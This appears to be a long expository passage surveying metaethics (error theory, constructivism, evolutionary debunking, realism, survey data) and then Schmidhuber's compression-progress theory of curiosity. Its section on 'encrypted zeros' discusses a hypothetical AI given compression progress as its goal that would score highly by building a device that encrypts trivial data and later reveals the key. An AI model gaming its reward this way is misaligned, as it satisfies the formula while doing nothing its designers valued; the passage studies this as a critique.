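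Mackie thought that people claim to describe objective values when they make ordinary moral judgements, and he concluded that all such judgements are false. Philosophers call this position *error theory*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Anti-Realism* contrasts it with views on which moral properties exist but are not objective.

*Expressivists* agree with Mackie that there are no objective values, but they don't think ordinary speakers are making a mistake. On their view, "understanding is good" expresses approval instead of describing a fact, somewhat as "hooray" does. A. J. Ayer defended a blunt version in 1936. Peter Geach later pointed out that people also use "good" without approving of anything, as in "if understanding is good, teaching is good". Someone who doubts that understanding is good can still accept that sentence. But "good" must mean the same there as in "understanding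 is good" if we are to conclude from the two that teaching is good. Simon Blackburn and Allan Gibbard have tried to explain such reasoning as consistency among attitudes or plans. Blackburn also thinks expressivists can say that cruelty would be wrong even if everyone approved of it, since this expresses disapproval of cruelty in that situation too. Expressivists of this kind can say almost everything that realists say, which makes it hard to state what the two sides disagree about.

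### Rawls's procedure and Korsgaard's regress

In 1980 Rawls published *Kantian Constructivism in Moral Theory*, which offered a kind of moral objectivity that didn't depend on the objects Mackie found strange. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics*, Rawls understood moral objectivity in terms of a social point of view that everyone can accept. He held that there are no moral facts apart from the procedure for constructing principles of justice.

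In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls had already distinguished two uses of a procedure. When people share a cake, they know in advance that equal slices are fair, and they can get equal slices by letting the person who cuts take the last one. When people make a series of fair bets, nobody can say in advance how much each should end up with, and any result is fair because the bets were fair. Rawls thought that principles of justice are correct in this second way, because of the procedure that produces them.

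Rawls's procedure is the *original position*, in which people choose principles for their society behind a "veil of ignorance" that hides their sex, class, religion and talents. Someone who doesn't know whether she is rich or poor can't choose rules to suit her own position. Rawls argued that people in this position would choose equal basic liberties, and would allow economic inequalities only if these also benefited the worst off.

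The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics* points out that the procedure's design already contains moral judgements, such as that people are free and equal and that race and class are irrelevant to what they deserve. This design suited Rawls, who was addressing citizens of liberal democracies and wanted to avoid metaphysics. But the procedure gives no reason to someone who rejects those judgements, and it doesn't apply to the nurse's proofs, so a constructivist about all value needs a starting point that assumes less.

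In *The Sources of Normativity* (1996), Korsgaard started from the fact that people value things at all. Her argument is a regress, which moves from something a person values to whatever made it possible to value that thing. Applied to the nurse, it goes:

1. The nurse wants to finish a proof, but she can step back from this desire and ask whether it gives her a reason to act.
2. She answers by appealing to a *practical identity*, a description under which she values herself, such as being a student of mathematics or someone's friend.
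3. She can question any of these identities and could give up any one of them. She can't give up all of them, because she would then have no reason to do anything.
4. She needs a practical identity only because she is human, which for Korsgaard means being a creature that reflects and needs reasons. So when she treats an identity as a source of reasons, she treats her own humanity as valuable.
5. Other people are human in the same sense, so she must value their humanity too.

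If the argument works, anyone who values anything is committed to morality, without any independent moral facts.

Critics object that step 4 doesn't follow. The nurse couldn't value anything without oxygen either, but that doesn't give oxygen final value. Korsgaard can answer that humanity is the source of the nurse's reasons, not just a condition for having them. But a source needn't have what it gives, as Rae Langton argued in 2007. For example, a registrar can marry a couple without being married.

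An egoist could object to step 5 by saying that his humanity matters to him and yours matters to you. Korsgaard replies that reasons are public, much as the meanings of words are. If a stranger shouts "Stop hurting me" at the nurse, the nurse can't hear this as mere noise, because she hears the stranger giving her a reason. The egoist can still say that he understands the stranger's reason but doesn't share it.

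A third criticism would apply even if every step of the argument were valid. David Enoch, an Israeli philosopher, asked in 2006 why, if agents must value humanity, anyone should care about being an agent. Someone could choose to be a "shmagent", who plans and acts much as agents do but without having to value humanity. Korsgaard thinks nobody can opt out of agency, since choosing to opt out is itself an action. Enoch answers that being unable to opt out doesn't by itself give anyone a reason to meet the standards of agency.

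### The Darwinian dilemma

Street also rejects independent truths about value, but she argues from where our values came from. Her paper is the best-known example of *evolutionary debunking*, an argument that the evolutionary origin of our value judgements gives us reason to doubt that they track independent truths. It runs:

1. Natural selection has had an enormous influence on what human beings value.
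2. A realist must say either that this influence is related to the independent truths about value or that it isn't.
3. If it isn't, our values are probably mostly mistaken, unless we have been extraordinarily lucky.
4. If it is, the relation must be that selection favoured ancestors who could grasp those truths, and this is a poor scientific explanation.
5. So realism leads either to scepticism about nearly all our values or to bad science.

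Street's evidence for the first step is the pattern in what people value. People everywhere tend to count their own survival, their children's interests and past favours as reasons to act. Nobody thinks they should scream at an object because it is purple, although that is a possible value. In her account, selection acted on simple tendencies, shared with other animals, to feel that a situation calls for a response. Reflection and culture then built on these tendencies, so people don't inherit finished moral judgements. If we had evolved more like lions, she suggests, males might feel that the situation called for killing another male's offspring, and our considered morality would probably look different. She admits that the evolutionary details are speculative and makes her conclusion conditional on them.

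If a realist denies any relation between natural selection and the truth about value, Street compares selection to wind and tides pushing a boat that is meant to reach Bermuda, where it could arrive only by luck. The realist may reply that centuries of reflection have corrected our values, as a sailor corrects course with a compass. Street answers that reflection only tests some values against others. When the nurse decides that she was wrong to favour a friend over a stranger, she relies on another value, such as fairness. If selection distorted all our values, it also distorted the ones she uses to make corrections.

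The realist who asserts a relation has to explain why perceiving value helped anyone to have children. Take the judgement that being helped is a reason to help in return. On the *tracking account*, it spread because it is true and our ancestors benefited from recognising such truths. Street prefers the *adaptive link account*, on which it spread because it led people to return favours, which brought them more help, and its truth played no part. The judgement works somewhat like the reflex that pulls a hand away from a hot surface, in that it connects a circumstance with a useful response.

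She gives three reasons for preferring this account. It doesn't require independent truths about value. It is clearer, because a creature that fails to notice a fire can get burned, but a truth about value can't physically harm a creature that fails to notice it. It also explains more, including tendencies that many people now think mistaken, such as treating outsiders worse than members of one's own group. If that bias is mistaken, the tracking account can't explain it as the perception of a truth. This last reason seems weaker, because a defender of the tracking account can say that our ability to perceive value, like eyesight, is sometimes wrong.

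Artiga (2015) argues in *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality* that the main objections to a tracking relation all fail. The idea is most plausible if values are natural facts. If what is good for people consists partly in stable cooperation, for example, noticing it would clearly have been useful to our ancestors. Street replies that the realist must then know that value consists in cooperation and not something else. People can only work that out by relying on their existing values, which brings the dilemma back.

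Realists can also compare value to astrophysics. Natural selection didn't favour ancestors who understood stars, but it gave us general abilities that we later used to understand them. Perhaps we discovered truths about value in the same way. Street thinks that grasping independent values would take a specialised capacity, which is as unlikely to arise as a by-product as the human eye. A realist can deny that the capacity needs to be specialised. The nurse's grasp of prime numbers also goes far beyond anything that helped her ancestors, and it seems to need only general reasoning. But general reasoning works from premises, and the dispute is about where our premises about value came from.

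The argument doesn't require every value to be an adaptation. Street says a similar dilemma arises for any good causal explanation of our values that doesn't mention independent truths. Even if the nurse loves number theory only because a teacher praised her, a realist still has to explain how the praise was related to the worth of number theory.

Street's opponents often reply that her argument proves too much. *Epistemic Companions-in-Guilt and Street's Darwinian Dilemma* (2011) states the common version of this reply, that if the argument defeats realism about reasons for action, it also defeats realism about reasons for belief. The claim that what we ought to believe depends on our attitudes is harder to accept than the same claim about what we ought to do. Street suspects that her dilemma does extend to reasons for belief, so she would accept the conclusion that her opponents find absurd.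 If it is absurd, her argument contains a mistake, but the comparison doesn't show where.

### The coherent Caligula

Constructivists hold that truths about value depend on what we value. If so, selection helped shape those truths by shaping our values, and there is no coincidence to explain. Street says that nothing was valuable before life began. Creatures then came to value things because those that valued certain things tended to survive.

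Street's own view, *Humean constructivism*, is that what a person has reason to do depends on which of their value judgements would survive scrutiny in light of all the others. Someone who thinks he should treat outsiders worse is therefore wrong if that judgement would not survive. Unlike Korsgaard, Street doesn't think that everyone who reflects must end up valuing humanity.

The hard case for constructivism is an imaginary Caligula who values torturing people for fun. He has made no factual error, and his other values all fit with this one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that on Street's view he has reasons to torture people. A constructivist can make this easier to accept by saying that real people are unlikely to be like him, that his victims and the rest of us have strong reasons to stop him, and that we can condemn him by our own values. But she can't say that he is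 overlooking anything. Most people feel that he is, and realism is the most straightforward view on which they are right.

The same theory implies that a person with suitably coherent values could have no reason to pull a drowning child out of a pond. It may also give too few answers about ordinary people, whose values conflict. Suppose the nurse thinks she should treat everyone equally and also put her friends first. She could become consistent by limiting either conviction. If neither revision fits the rest of her values better, the theory doesn't determine what she has reason to do.

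### Parfit on agony

In *On What Matters* (2011), Parfit used a case like Caligula's to argue against every theory that bases a person's reasons on their desires or values. He says we all have a reason to want to avoid future agony. But someone could know that an event will cause him agony, think about it carefully, and still have no desire to avoid it. These theories imply that he has no reason to avoid it, so Parfit concludes that they are false.

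The obvious reply is that agony wouldn't be agony if the person didn't want it to stop, so he will certainly have the desire when the time comes. But he can still lack any concern now for that future desire. A theorist could let future desires give present reasons, but Parfit can then ask why they should. If the answer is that it matters whether someone will be in agony, the reason no longer comes from the desires.

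Parfit had described a more peculiar man in *Reasons and Persons*. The man cares about his future pains and pleasures in the normal way, except for those that will come on a future Tuesday, which don't matter to him at all. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight pain on Wednesday. He knows he will be the one who suffers, and he has no strange theory about Tuesdays. Parfit thinks his preference is irrational. If the man's values are otherwise coherent, Street's view seems to imply that he should schedule a painful operation for a Tuesday and decline the anaesthetic.

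Street defended this conclusion in a later essay. *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) reports that she distinguishes two ways of imagining the man. In one, his preferences change at midnight and he bitterly regrets the booking. He is then less like one coherent person than a series of people in conflict, with the earlier ones plotting to make the Tuesday one suffer. In the other, he remains indifferent during the operation, and it becomes doubtful that he is in agony at all. The paper replies that there is a third possibility. Perhaps he screams and hates the sensation on Tuesday, but still thinks that, all things considered, pain on this day is no reason to have chosen differently. That man is a single agent who is really suffering, and his indifference still looks like a mistake.

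These cases show what we would have to accept if we gave up realism, but they don't explain how we could know independent truths about value. Street can say that the man's indifference seems absurd to us because creatures that ignored injuries on one day of every week would have left fewer descendants.

### Enoch's case for realism

Mackie's argument from queerness left open whether anything requires us to believe in objective values. In 1977, the year Mackie's book appeared, the American philosopher Gilbert Harman argued that nothing we observe requires it. When a physicist sees a trail in a cloud chamber and thinks "there goes a proton", the best explanation of her thought includes a proton. But when someone sees children setting fire to a cat and thinks "that's wrong", the observer's upbringing and psychology explain the thought, and the wrongness of the act adds nothing to the explanation.

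Enoch, in *Taking Morality Seriously* (2011), is willing to grant this. He argues that explaining things isn't the only project we can't do without:

1. People can't avoid deliberating about what to do.
2. To deliberate is to try to find out which option one has most reason to choose, and this makes sense only if there is an answer to find.
3. If a project is unavoidable in this way, we are justified in believing in whatever it can't do without.
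4. So we are justified in believing in truths about reasons that don't depend on us.

To the nurse, choosing a career at eighteen felt different from picking one of two identical tins of soup, because she thought she could get it wrong. A constructivist can accept this and say that the right answer depended on her deeper values, which she had to discover. Enoch thinks this isn't enough, because someone deliberating can question whether any given desire is worth acting on. The constructivist can accept that too, provided the person questions only a few desires at a time and relies on the others meanwhile. So deliberation clearly requires answers that don't depend on the choice itself, but it is less clear that it requires answers independent of all the person's attitudes.

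Others object that needing something to be true doesn't make it more likely to be true. Enoch replies that scientists face the same objection. They believe in protons because protons best explain what they observe, but our need for explanations doesn't guarantee that the world contains whatever would satisfy it. If that need can justify belief, he sees no reason why the need to deliberate can't. One difference is that belief in protons leads to predictions that can fail, and belief in independent values doesn't.

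In his reply to Street, Enoch accepts that natural selection didn't track value but denies that a match between our values and the truth would be a coincidence. Two clocks, for example, can agree without affecting each other because the same person set them both. Enoch suggests that survival, roughly what selection promotes, is at least somewhat good. Because selection pushed us to value things that help us survive, it pushed us towards values that are partly true, and reflection can improve on them. Philosophers call this a *third-factor* explanation, because survival connects our values to the truth without either causing the other.

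Street objects that this assumes what is in question, since selection also gave us the belief that survival is good. Enoch can answer that nobody can defend a whole class of beliefs without relying on any of them. Even a test of eyesight requires someone to read the results. But an eye test can reveal bad eyesight, while almost any set of values would pass Enoch's test. Creatures that had evolved to value their own pain could argue that pain is good and that selection pushed them to value it, so their values are on the right track. Enoch concedes that some luck remains, because selection happened to promote something good. He thinks this counts against his theory but does not refute it.

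Skarsaune (2011), in *Darwin and moral realism*, defends realism without assuming that survival is good. He considers whether pleasure is usually good and pain usually bad. If so, selection has led us to roughly correct beliefs by making us enjoy certain things and think them good. If not, many of our values are mistaken, and realists should admit it. He concludes that, either way, evolution adds nothing to the doubts realists already faced. His argument shows that realism is consistent with the biology, but not whether pleasure is in fact usually good and pain usually bad.

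Some recent criticism of realism concerns how knowing a truth about value could guide anyone. In *Good as Usual* (2025), the Oxford philosopher Timothy Williamson defends realism and treats inquiry into value as much like other inquiry. Clarke-Doane (2026), in *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual*, accepts much of this but argues that scientists choose the vocabulary that divides the world most naturally, whereas conclusions about what is good should ideally lead to action. Suppose that killing one person to save five counts as "good" in our language but not in a slightly different one. Even if our language is the more natural, it doesn't obviously follow that we should kill the one. Clarke-Doane also rejects Enoch's remark that realists can treat the existence of abstract objects with "metaphysical nonchalance". Neither point shows that realism is false, but if the first is right, a realist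 needs more than true beliefs about value to settle what to do.

### Goodness known by feeling it

In *The Feeling of Value* (2016), the American philosopher Sharon Hewitt Rawlette argues that goodness is a quality of pleasant experience. She thinks we learn what goodness is by feeling it, as we learn what red looks like by seeing it, and that we know it more directly this way than any argument could show. When the nurse understands a difficult proof and is overjoyed, the goodness of her joy is part of how it feels, not a judgment she makes afterward about a neutral sensation. Rawlette is both a realist and a hedonist, who holds that other things are worth having only for the experiences they bring.

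This seems to avoid the coincidence in Street's argument. Suppose selection had made us enjoy bitter roots and hate ripe fruit. On Rawlette's view, the joy of eating bitter roots would have been good, and the people who felt it would have known so. Selection determines what causes joy, but if she is right, it can't separate the feeling from its goodness. The belief that joy is good would therefore not be one that selection would have given us even if it were false.

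Street anticipates an appeal to pain and thinks it would fail. She asks whether a sensation could be a pain even if the person feeling it didn't mind it. Some patients report, after certain drugs or operations, that a terrible pain feels the same but no longer bothers them. If that still counts as pain, it isn't clear that it is bad for them. If it doesn't, then minding the sensation is part of what makes it pain, so the badness of pain depends on an attitude. She says a parallel argument applies to pleasure.

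Realists have a good answer to this. Parfit, for one, thought that our dislike of a sensation is part of what makes having it bad. Street herself allows that Hitler's depravity depended on his attitudes, and that a realist can accept this because the judgement "anyone with those attitudes is depraved" needn't depend on anyone's attitudes. A realist can treat pain the same way. Whether the nurse is in pain depends on her reaction, but the truth that it is bad for people to have feelings they hate may not depend on any further attitude.

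The more serious difficulty is that introspection may not reveal as much as Rawlette needs. The nurse can tell by introspection that her joy feels good and that she wants it to continue. A constructivist accepts both and says that the joy is good because she likes it. Looking more closely at the feeling doesn't seem to settle whether that is right or whether she likes the joy because it is already good. Rawlette would say that the felt quality is goodness itself, but that is a theory about the feeling rather than something the nurse feels.

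The nurse also feels only her own joy. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer, who defend a version of Sidgwick's hedonism in *The Point of View of the Universe* (2014), rely on reason to get from valuing one's own joy to valuing everyone's. They argue that evolution debunks some moral convictions but not others. The conviction that people should put their own children first loses support because evolution easily explains it. The principle that everyone's good matters equally is harder to explain this way, because acting on it means helping strangers to one's own disadvantage. They conclude that we may know that principle by reason.

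Guy Kahane, a philosopher at Oxford, replied in 2014 with a dilemma. Evolution explains why we think suffering is bad at least as easily as it explains why we favour our children. If an evolutionary explanation defeats a conviction, we must give up the belief that suffering is bad, and a principle of equal concern has nothing to apply to. If some convictions survive such an explanation, the conviction that we may favour our children might survive too.

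A hedonist can answer that feeling independently supports the belief about suffering, while nothing similar supports partiality. This defence therefore depends on the claim to direct knowledge. If introspection reveals value and not only liking, it supports the belief that one's own present joy is good, but as with the toothache, it doesn't support the claim that nothing else is good.

### Yudkowsky's fixed standard

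In blog essays from 2008, Yudkowsky proposed that truths about value can be objective even though nothing would make every mind care about them. On his account, "good" refers to a particular standard that humans happen to embody, not to whatever the speaker currently wants. The standard includes life, joy, friendship, fairness and much else, along with our ways of reasoning about them.

*Sorting Pebbles Into Correct Heaps* describes imaginary creatures who care only about making heaps of the correct size. Heaps of 7 and 13 pebbles seem correct to them, and a heap of 8 doesn't. The creatures have no general theory of correctness, but readers soon see that they want prime numbers. A creature who thinks 91 is correct is mistaken, because 91 is 7 times 13, and a person could show it the error. But that person could agree with the creatures about which heaps are prime and still have no wish to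 build any. Likewise, the creatures could work out exactly what humans mean by "good" and still care only about pebbles.

So on Yudkowsky's view, people can discover truths about value and be wrong about them, just as they can be wrong about whether a large number is prime. If everyone took a pill that made murder seem attractive, murder wouldn't become good. People would have stopped caring about goodness and started caring about something else. Lewis had considered tying value to our actual dispositions in a similar way.

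Without mentioning Yudkowsky, Street calls this kind of theory "rigidifying" because it fixes the meaning of "good" by our actual attitudes. She doesn't count it as realism. If another species fixed its word by its own attitudes, neither species would be mistaken, and they would be talking past each other. Yudkowsky accepts that, but he doesn't think it makes goodness depend on us, any more than 7 depends on the pebble-sorters to be prime. Street and Yudkowsky agree more than their labels suggest, but they differ about Caligula. Street says he has a reason to torture people because his own values support it, while Yudkowsky can say that torture is bad and that Caligula doesn't care.

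| View | Is Caligula mistaken in valuing torture? | If a pill made everyone love cruelty, would cruelty become good? |
|---|---|---|
| Realism (Parfit, Enoch) | Yes | No |
| Humean constructivism (Street) | No, if his values are fully coherent | It could become good for those who took the pill |
| Fixed standard (Yudkowsky) | Only if he thinks torture is good; otherwise he just doesn't care about goodness | No |
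| Expressivism (Blackburn) | Yes, said by someone who disapproves of torture | No, said by someone who disapproves of cruelty |

The fixed standard gives the answers most people want about the pill, but the realist will object that it gets them too easily. The people who took the pill could define their own word "good" by their own standard and say, truly in their language, that cruelty is "good". Yudkowsky has to accept that nothing outside the two standards favours ours. He thinks this shouldn't trouble us, because we are already using our standard when we ask which one we *should* follow.

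Yudkowsky's account also requires that different people embody nearly the same standard. If the nurse and her neighbour embody different ones, they aren't really disagreeing when they argue about euthanasia. He relies on the similarity of human brains, but surveys find that individuals want quite different things. Their values might converge if they knew more and thought more clearly, but nobody has shown that they would.

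### What philosophers and other people believe

Bourget and Chalmers's *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey* covered metaethics as well as the experience machine, and 1,785 English-speaking philosophers took part. Of the 1,719 who answered the question about moral realism, 62% favored realism and 26% anti-realism, according to PhilPapers' *Survey Results*. Another question offered five theories of morality to 1,024 philosophers, who could endorse more than one.

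| Theory of morality | Share who accept or lean towards it |
|---|---|
| Naturalist realism (moral facts are natural facts) | 32% |
| Non-naturalism (moral facts are not natural facts) | 27% |
| Constructivism | 21% |
| Expressivism | 11% |
| Error theory | 5% |

The majority for realism is probably smaller by Street's definition of realism. She counts Railton's account of a person's good as antirealist, for example, and some of the 32% may hold similar views. The questions were also about morality, and philosophers are more evenly divided about other values. On aesthetic value, 44% said it is objective and 41% said it is subjective. On the meaning of life, 33% said it is subjective, 32% said it is objective, and 16% said life has no meaning. The nurse's love of proofs may have more in common with aesthetic value and the meaning of life than with the wrongness of murder.

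Some realists also argue that morality seems objective to ordinary people, and that we should assume things are as they seem until we have a reason not to. In *Anti-Realist Pluralism*, Pölzler and Wright (2019) tested whether ordinary people do see morality as objective. They first listed ten faults in earlier studies. One of those studies told children that Sarah thinks hitting other children is okay and Sophie thinks it is wrong, and then asked whether only one belief was right. A child who says that only Sophie is right may simply be saying that hitting is wrong.

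Pölzler and Wright therefore began by teaching their participants the difference between a moral judgement and a claim about the nature of morality, and tested them on it twice. The participants then did five tasks about morality in general and others about particular moral statements. One of the general tasks offered six theories to choose from. Another asked whether moral facts are more like discoveries, divine commandments, cultural inventions, individual inventions or illusions. Most participants denied that there are objective truths about most or all moral issues. Many thought that the truth of a moral statement depends on their own beliefs and their culture's.

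Earlier studies had mostly found that people treat some moral issues as objective and others not. A review of Pölzler's *Moral Reality and the Empirical Sciences* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews reports his view that the existing studies are inconclusive but, if anything, suggest that people don't consistently experience morality as objective. The later study is better designed, and it counts against the realists' appeal to common sense. But the training may have influenced the answers, since people who have just practised setting their moral convictions aside might find it easier to doubt that those convictions are objective. Bush and Moss (2020), in *Misunderstanding Metaethics*, point out that all this research assumes participants understand the questions as the researchers intend. Two comprehension tests reduce that worry, but someone can pass both and still read "cultures determine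 the moral facts" as a remark about how people come to believe what they do.

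## Formulas for the worth of knowledge and civilisation, from 1990

In 1990 the German computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber published a design for a program that explores its surroundings without being told what to look for. One part of the program predicts what it will observe next. Another part chooses the actions and earns a reward whenever the first part is wrong, because mistakes usually show where there is still something to learn. Schmidhuber (2010) explains in *Formal Theory of Creativity, Fun, and Intrinsic Motivation (1990–2010)* that random noise never stops producing mistakes, so the program could keep watching a badly tuned television forever and learn nothing. In 1991 he changed the design to reward improvements in the predictions.

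Schmidhuber made that change the basis of a theory of why people enjoy science, art, music and jokes. Moore and Ross had counted knowledge or the enjoyment of beauty among the final goods, but they could rank such goods only roughly. Schmidhuber's formula is short enough to program. If the formula measures the worth of science, art, music and jokes as well as their appeal, it is a short rule for a large part of what people value.

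### Compression progress

In Schmidhuber's theory, an observer keeps a complete record of what it has seen and done, and looks for shorter descriptions that still let it reproduce every detail. Any regularity can help shorten the record. For example, because the sun rises every day, the observer can store one description of daylight and reuse it each morning. *Compression progress* is the number of bits the observer saves in storing its record when it learns a new regularity.

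Schmidhuber (2008), in *Driven by Compression Progress*, turns this into a reward. Let *h* be the record so far, and let C(*p*, *h*) be the number of bits the observer needs when it uses the program *p* to reproduce *h*. If learning replaces an old program with a new one, the reward is

$$r = C(p_{\text{old}}, h) - C(p_{\text{new}}, h)$$

Both programs have to reproduce the same record. Otherwise the observer would lose points whenever it saw anything new, since a longer record usually takes more bits. With invented numbers, some typical cases are:

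| What the observer studies | Bits before | Bits after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A dark room that it knows will stay dark | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| White noise on a screen | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 0 |
| The movements of the planets, while it learns the law of gravity | 60,000 | 50,000 | 10,000 |
| The same movements, once it knows the law | 50,000 | 50,000 | 0 |

The dark room scores zero because the observer has already found all its regularity, and the noise scores zero because it has none. Schmidhuber gives the example of a world of red and blue boxes, in which each red box contains a new pattern that is easy to learn and each blue box contains noise. An observer rewarded for compression progress soon learns to open only the red boxes.

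A record's Kolmogorov complexity is the length of its shortest possible description. The total reward from a record therefore cannot exceed the length of the first description minus that complexity, and an observer has to find or make new data to earn more.

Schmidhuber defines the beauty of a thing, for a given observer, by how few bits the observer needs to describe it. Its interestingness is the rate at which that number is falling. A proof that someone knows by heart can still be beautiful to them after it has stopped being interesting. He applies the same idea to music. People want a song with a pattern they can nearly hear, rather than one they have just heard ten times or one so strange that it sounds like noise. He thinks jokes work by connecting familiar ideas in a way that makes the combination shorter to describe than its parts. When he learned to juggle as an adult, he noticed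 himself grinning in the mirror each time he improved, and his small daughter grinned the same way when she first stood up.

These examples are suggestive, but nobody measured them in bits. Schmidhuber also deliberately excludes the pleasure of a hot bath on a cold day and the beauty of a song that reminds someone of a first kiss, because those rewards don't come from learning. So even if he is right about curiosity, his formula covers only some of the things people enjoy.

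### The encrypted zeros

Schmidhuber presented the theory on 3 October 2009 at the Singularity Summit, a conference about the future of artificial intelligence. The New Atlantis (2009), an American magazine, covered the talk live. Its writer objected that compression is the opposite of most creativity, arguing that simple equations for fractals may lie behind a Jackson Pollock painting, but people admire the painting and not the equations.

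Yudkowsky was in the audience and raised a different objection in the question session. He recalls it in *AI Alignment*, the text of a 2016 talk published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. By his account, Schmidhuber had offered compression progress as the only goal people needed to program into a powerful AI, since it would lead the AI to do science and make art. Yudkowsky replied that the AI would score far higher by building a device that encrypts a stream of regular data and later reveals the key.

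Suppose the device encrypts a million zeros with a 256-bit key. The key generates a long stream of bits that looks random, and the device combines this stream with the zeros. Without the key, the observer can find no pattern in the result and has to store all of it. Once the device displays the key, the observer can store the key and a short program that regenerates everything. If that program takes 2,000 bits, the count is:

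| | Law of gravity | Encrypted zeros |
|---|---|---|
| Bits before | 60,000 | 1,000,000 for the stream + 256 for the key |
| Bits after | 50,000 | 2,000 for the program + 256 for the key |
| Reward | 10,000 | 998,000 |

The zeros score nearly a hundred times as high as the law of gravity. An ordinary laptop can encrypt a million bits in a fraction of a second, and the device can then pick a new key and start again. The second round scores even higher because the observer already has the program. A scientist who found a law as useful as Newton's every year would still score lower than the device.

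Yudkowsky's account is the main evidence that Schmidhuber was proposing a goal for AI as well as a theory of curiosity. The New Atlantis report mentions no such proposal, but it doesn't cover the question session. In his 2008 paper, Schmidhuber says that the real goal of many intelligent systems is to solve problems set from outside, and he defends curiosity as a way to help them do so. Yudkowsky's objection may therefore apply to a stronger claim than the one in the paper, though it is still a good test of that stronger claim.

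### Attempts to save the formula

Schmidhuber's defenders could try changing the formula so that it ignores computing time. *Compression Progress, Pseudorandomness, & Hyperbolic Discounting* (Looks, 2010) examines a version of the objection that Looks credits to Steve Rayhawk, in which a short random seed generates a long sequence that appears random. The objection fails under that change, because an observer with unlimited time could try every possible seed until one reproduced the start of the sequence. The observer would then already have a short description of the sequence and would gain nothing from being told the seed.

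Another version of Schmidhuber's formula adds the logarithm of the program's running time to its length, so halving the time reduces the total by one bit. Looks calculates that under this version the seed would save only about the logarithm of its length, which is 8 bits for a 256-bit seed. That seems too low. A program that searches for the seed must store about 256 bits of the sequence to recognise the right one, and its very long running time adds about 256 more, so revealing the seed should save roughly 256 bits. Both figures are far smaller than the 10,000 for the law of gravity.

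But neither version describes a real observer. No computer could try 2^256 seeds before the Sun burned out, and Looks points out that the theory is meant for observers with limited time. Unlimited time would also remove the reward for mathematics. A few lines of code generate every prime number, so an observer that could run them without limit would save almost nothing by proving theorems about primes. The nurse makes progress only because she can't do this. If the theory takes her limits into account when she studies number theory, it should also do so when she watches the encrypted stream.

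Looks suggests weighting the data by importance instead, so that progress on faces, books and personal relationships would count but progress on random-looking sequences wouldn't. This deals with the device, but somebody has to supply the weights, which would contain most of the information about what people care about. He admits the result is less elegant.

Another reply is that an observer who built the device would be cheating itself, because it already knows that the hidden message is all zeros and so learns nothing when the key appears. The formula doesn't support this complaint, because knowing the message doesn't help the observer store the encrypted stream in less space until the key arrives. The observer would be cheating only if it also knew the key beforehand, and then the formula would give no reward. People who say that nothing worth knowing has come out of the device are relying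 on a standard that isn't in the formula.

People also hide patterns so that they or others can enjoy finding them, as crossword setters do every day. Solvers don't think they are cheating by enjoying a crossword, but they also don't think a million crosswords would be better than physics.

A defender might propose counting only progress on data that the observer did not help make. That rule would exclude art, which Schmidhuber regards as data that artists make to discover new patterns in it, and probably most scientific experiments. It would also fail if the nurse found a device that someone else had built.

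The best defence of the theory is that it describes curiosity and makes no claim about what is good. Schmidhuber assumes from the start that compressing the past is worth doing because it usually helps an observer predict the future. Its value is thus instrumental, and he concedes that curiosity can sometimes do harm. Looks thinks the device is a problem even for this modest version, because most people would find it very boring despite its high score. But a human being can't remember a million bits or run a cipher in her head. The stream looks like noise to her both before and after the key appears, so the theory correctly predicts that she will lose interest. This explanation wouldn't apply to a computer that could do the decoding. The objection therefore leaves Schmidhuber's account of human curiosity mostly intact, but it refutes the claim that compression progress is what makes knowledge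 good.

Looks's second criticism does concern human curiosity. People discount later rewards steeply at first and then more gently, roughly by dividing a reward by one plus the delay. Offered 6 units of insight now or 10 tomorrow, someone who discounts like this takes the 6, because the 10 feel like 5. Asked ten days earlier, the same person would prefer to wait for the 10, since 10 divided by 12 is more than 6 divided by 11. Looks suggests that people therefore enjoy works that stop them from taking all the insight at once. Few readers would want a detective novel to name the murderer on the first page, even though this would save them the same number of bits sooner.

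Researchers have continued to develop the theory as a guide for building AI systems. Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026), in *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*, observe that the earlier formulas measure progress only after the work of learning is done. They redefine a thing's interestingness as the progress an observer can expect to make on it. They prove that expected progress falls exponentially as the observer goes longer without a breakthrough, and report consistent results from experiments with three simple kinds of computer program. An observer that judged only by its past progress would give up on the encrypted stream long before the key appeared, while one that knew how the device worked would wait because it had good reason to expect progress. The new definition makes curiosity more practical, but it still doesn't distinguish trivial discoveries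 from important ones.

### Experiments on learning progress

Psychologists have tested whether people choose activities on which they are improving. Ten, Kaushik and colleagues (2021), in *Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration*, asked 382 people to play an online game about four families of monsters. On each turn a player picked a family, saw one of its members, guessed which of two foods it liked, and learned the answer. The families' tastes differed in how hard they were to learn, and one family's tastes were random. After 15 compulsory turns with each family, players chose freely among the families for 250 turns.

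The researchers told 196 of the players to learn as much as they could about all the families, because there would be a test. They told the other 186 only to choose whatever they liked. The two groups divided their time differently:

| What decided a monster's taste | Players told to prepare for a test | Players free to choose |
|---|---|---|
| Its only varying feature | 21% | 33% |
| One of its two varying features | 19% | 21% |
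| Both varying features together | 23% | 22% |
| Nothing (random) | 37% | 23% |

Ten and colleagues fitted mathematical models to each player's sequence of choices. The best-fitting models included both the player's success rate with a family and learning progress, meaning the recent change in that success. People used their success rate to avoid families that had become too easy, and their sense of progress to avoid the random family, which they couldn't learn. Players who were trying to learn still spent more time on the random family than on any other, much as Schmidhuber's 1990 program would have done. This seems awkward for the theory, but they may have been looking for a rule, since they had no way of knowing there wasn't one.

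Many players chose hard tasks without being told to learn. Of those who were free to choose, 52 mastered all three learnable families, compared with 88 of those preparing for the test. The players who learned most tended to choose tasks of medium difficulty.

The study supports a theory related to Schmidhuber's more than it supports his own, because learning progress in the game isn't the same as bits saved. Someone who guesses at random between two foods needs one bit to store each answer. If she can predict the answer 75% of the time, she needs about 0.81 bits, and if she is always right, she needs none. Going from 50% to 75% saves about 0.19 bits per answer, and going from 75% to 100% saves about 0.81, though both steps raise the success rate by 25 percentage points. An experiment could test which step people find more rewarding, but this one was not designed to.

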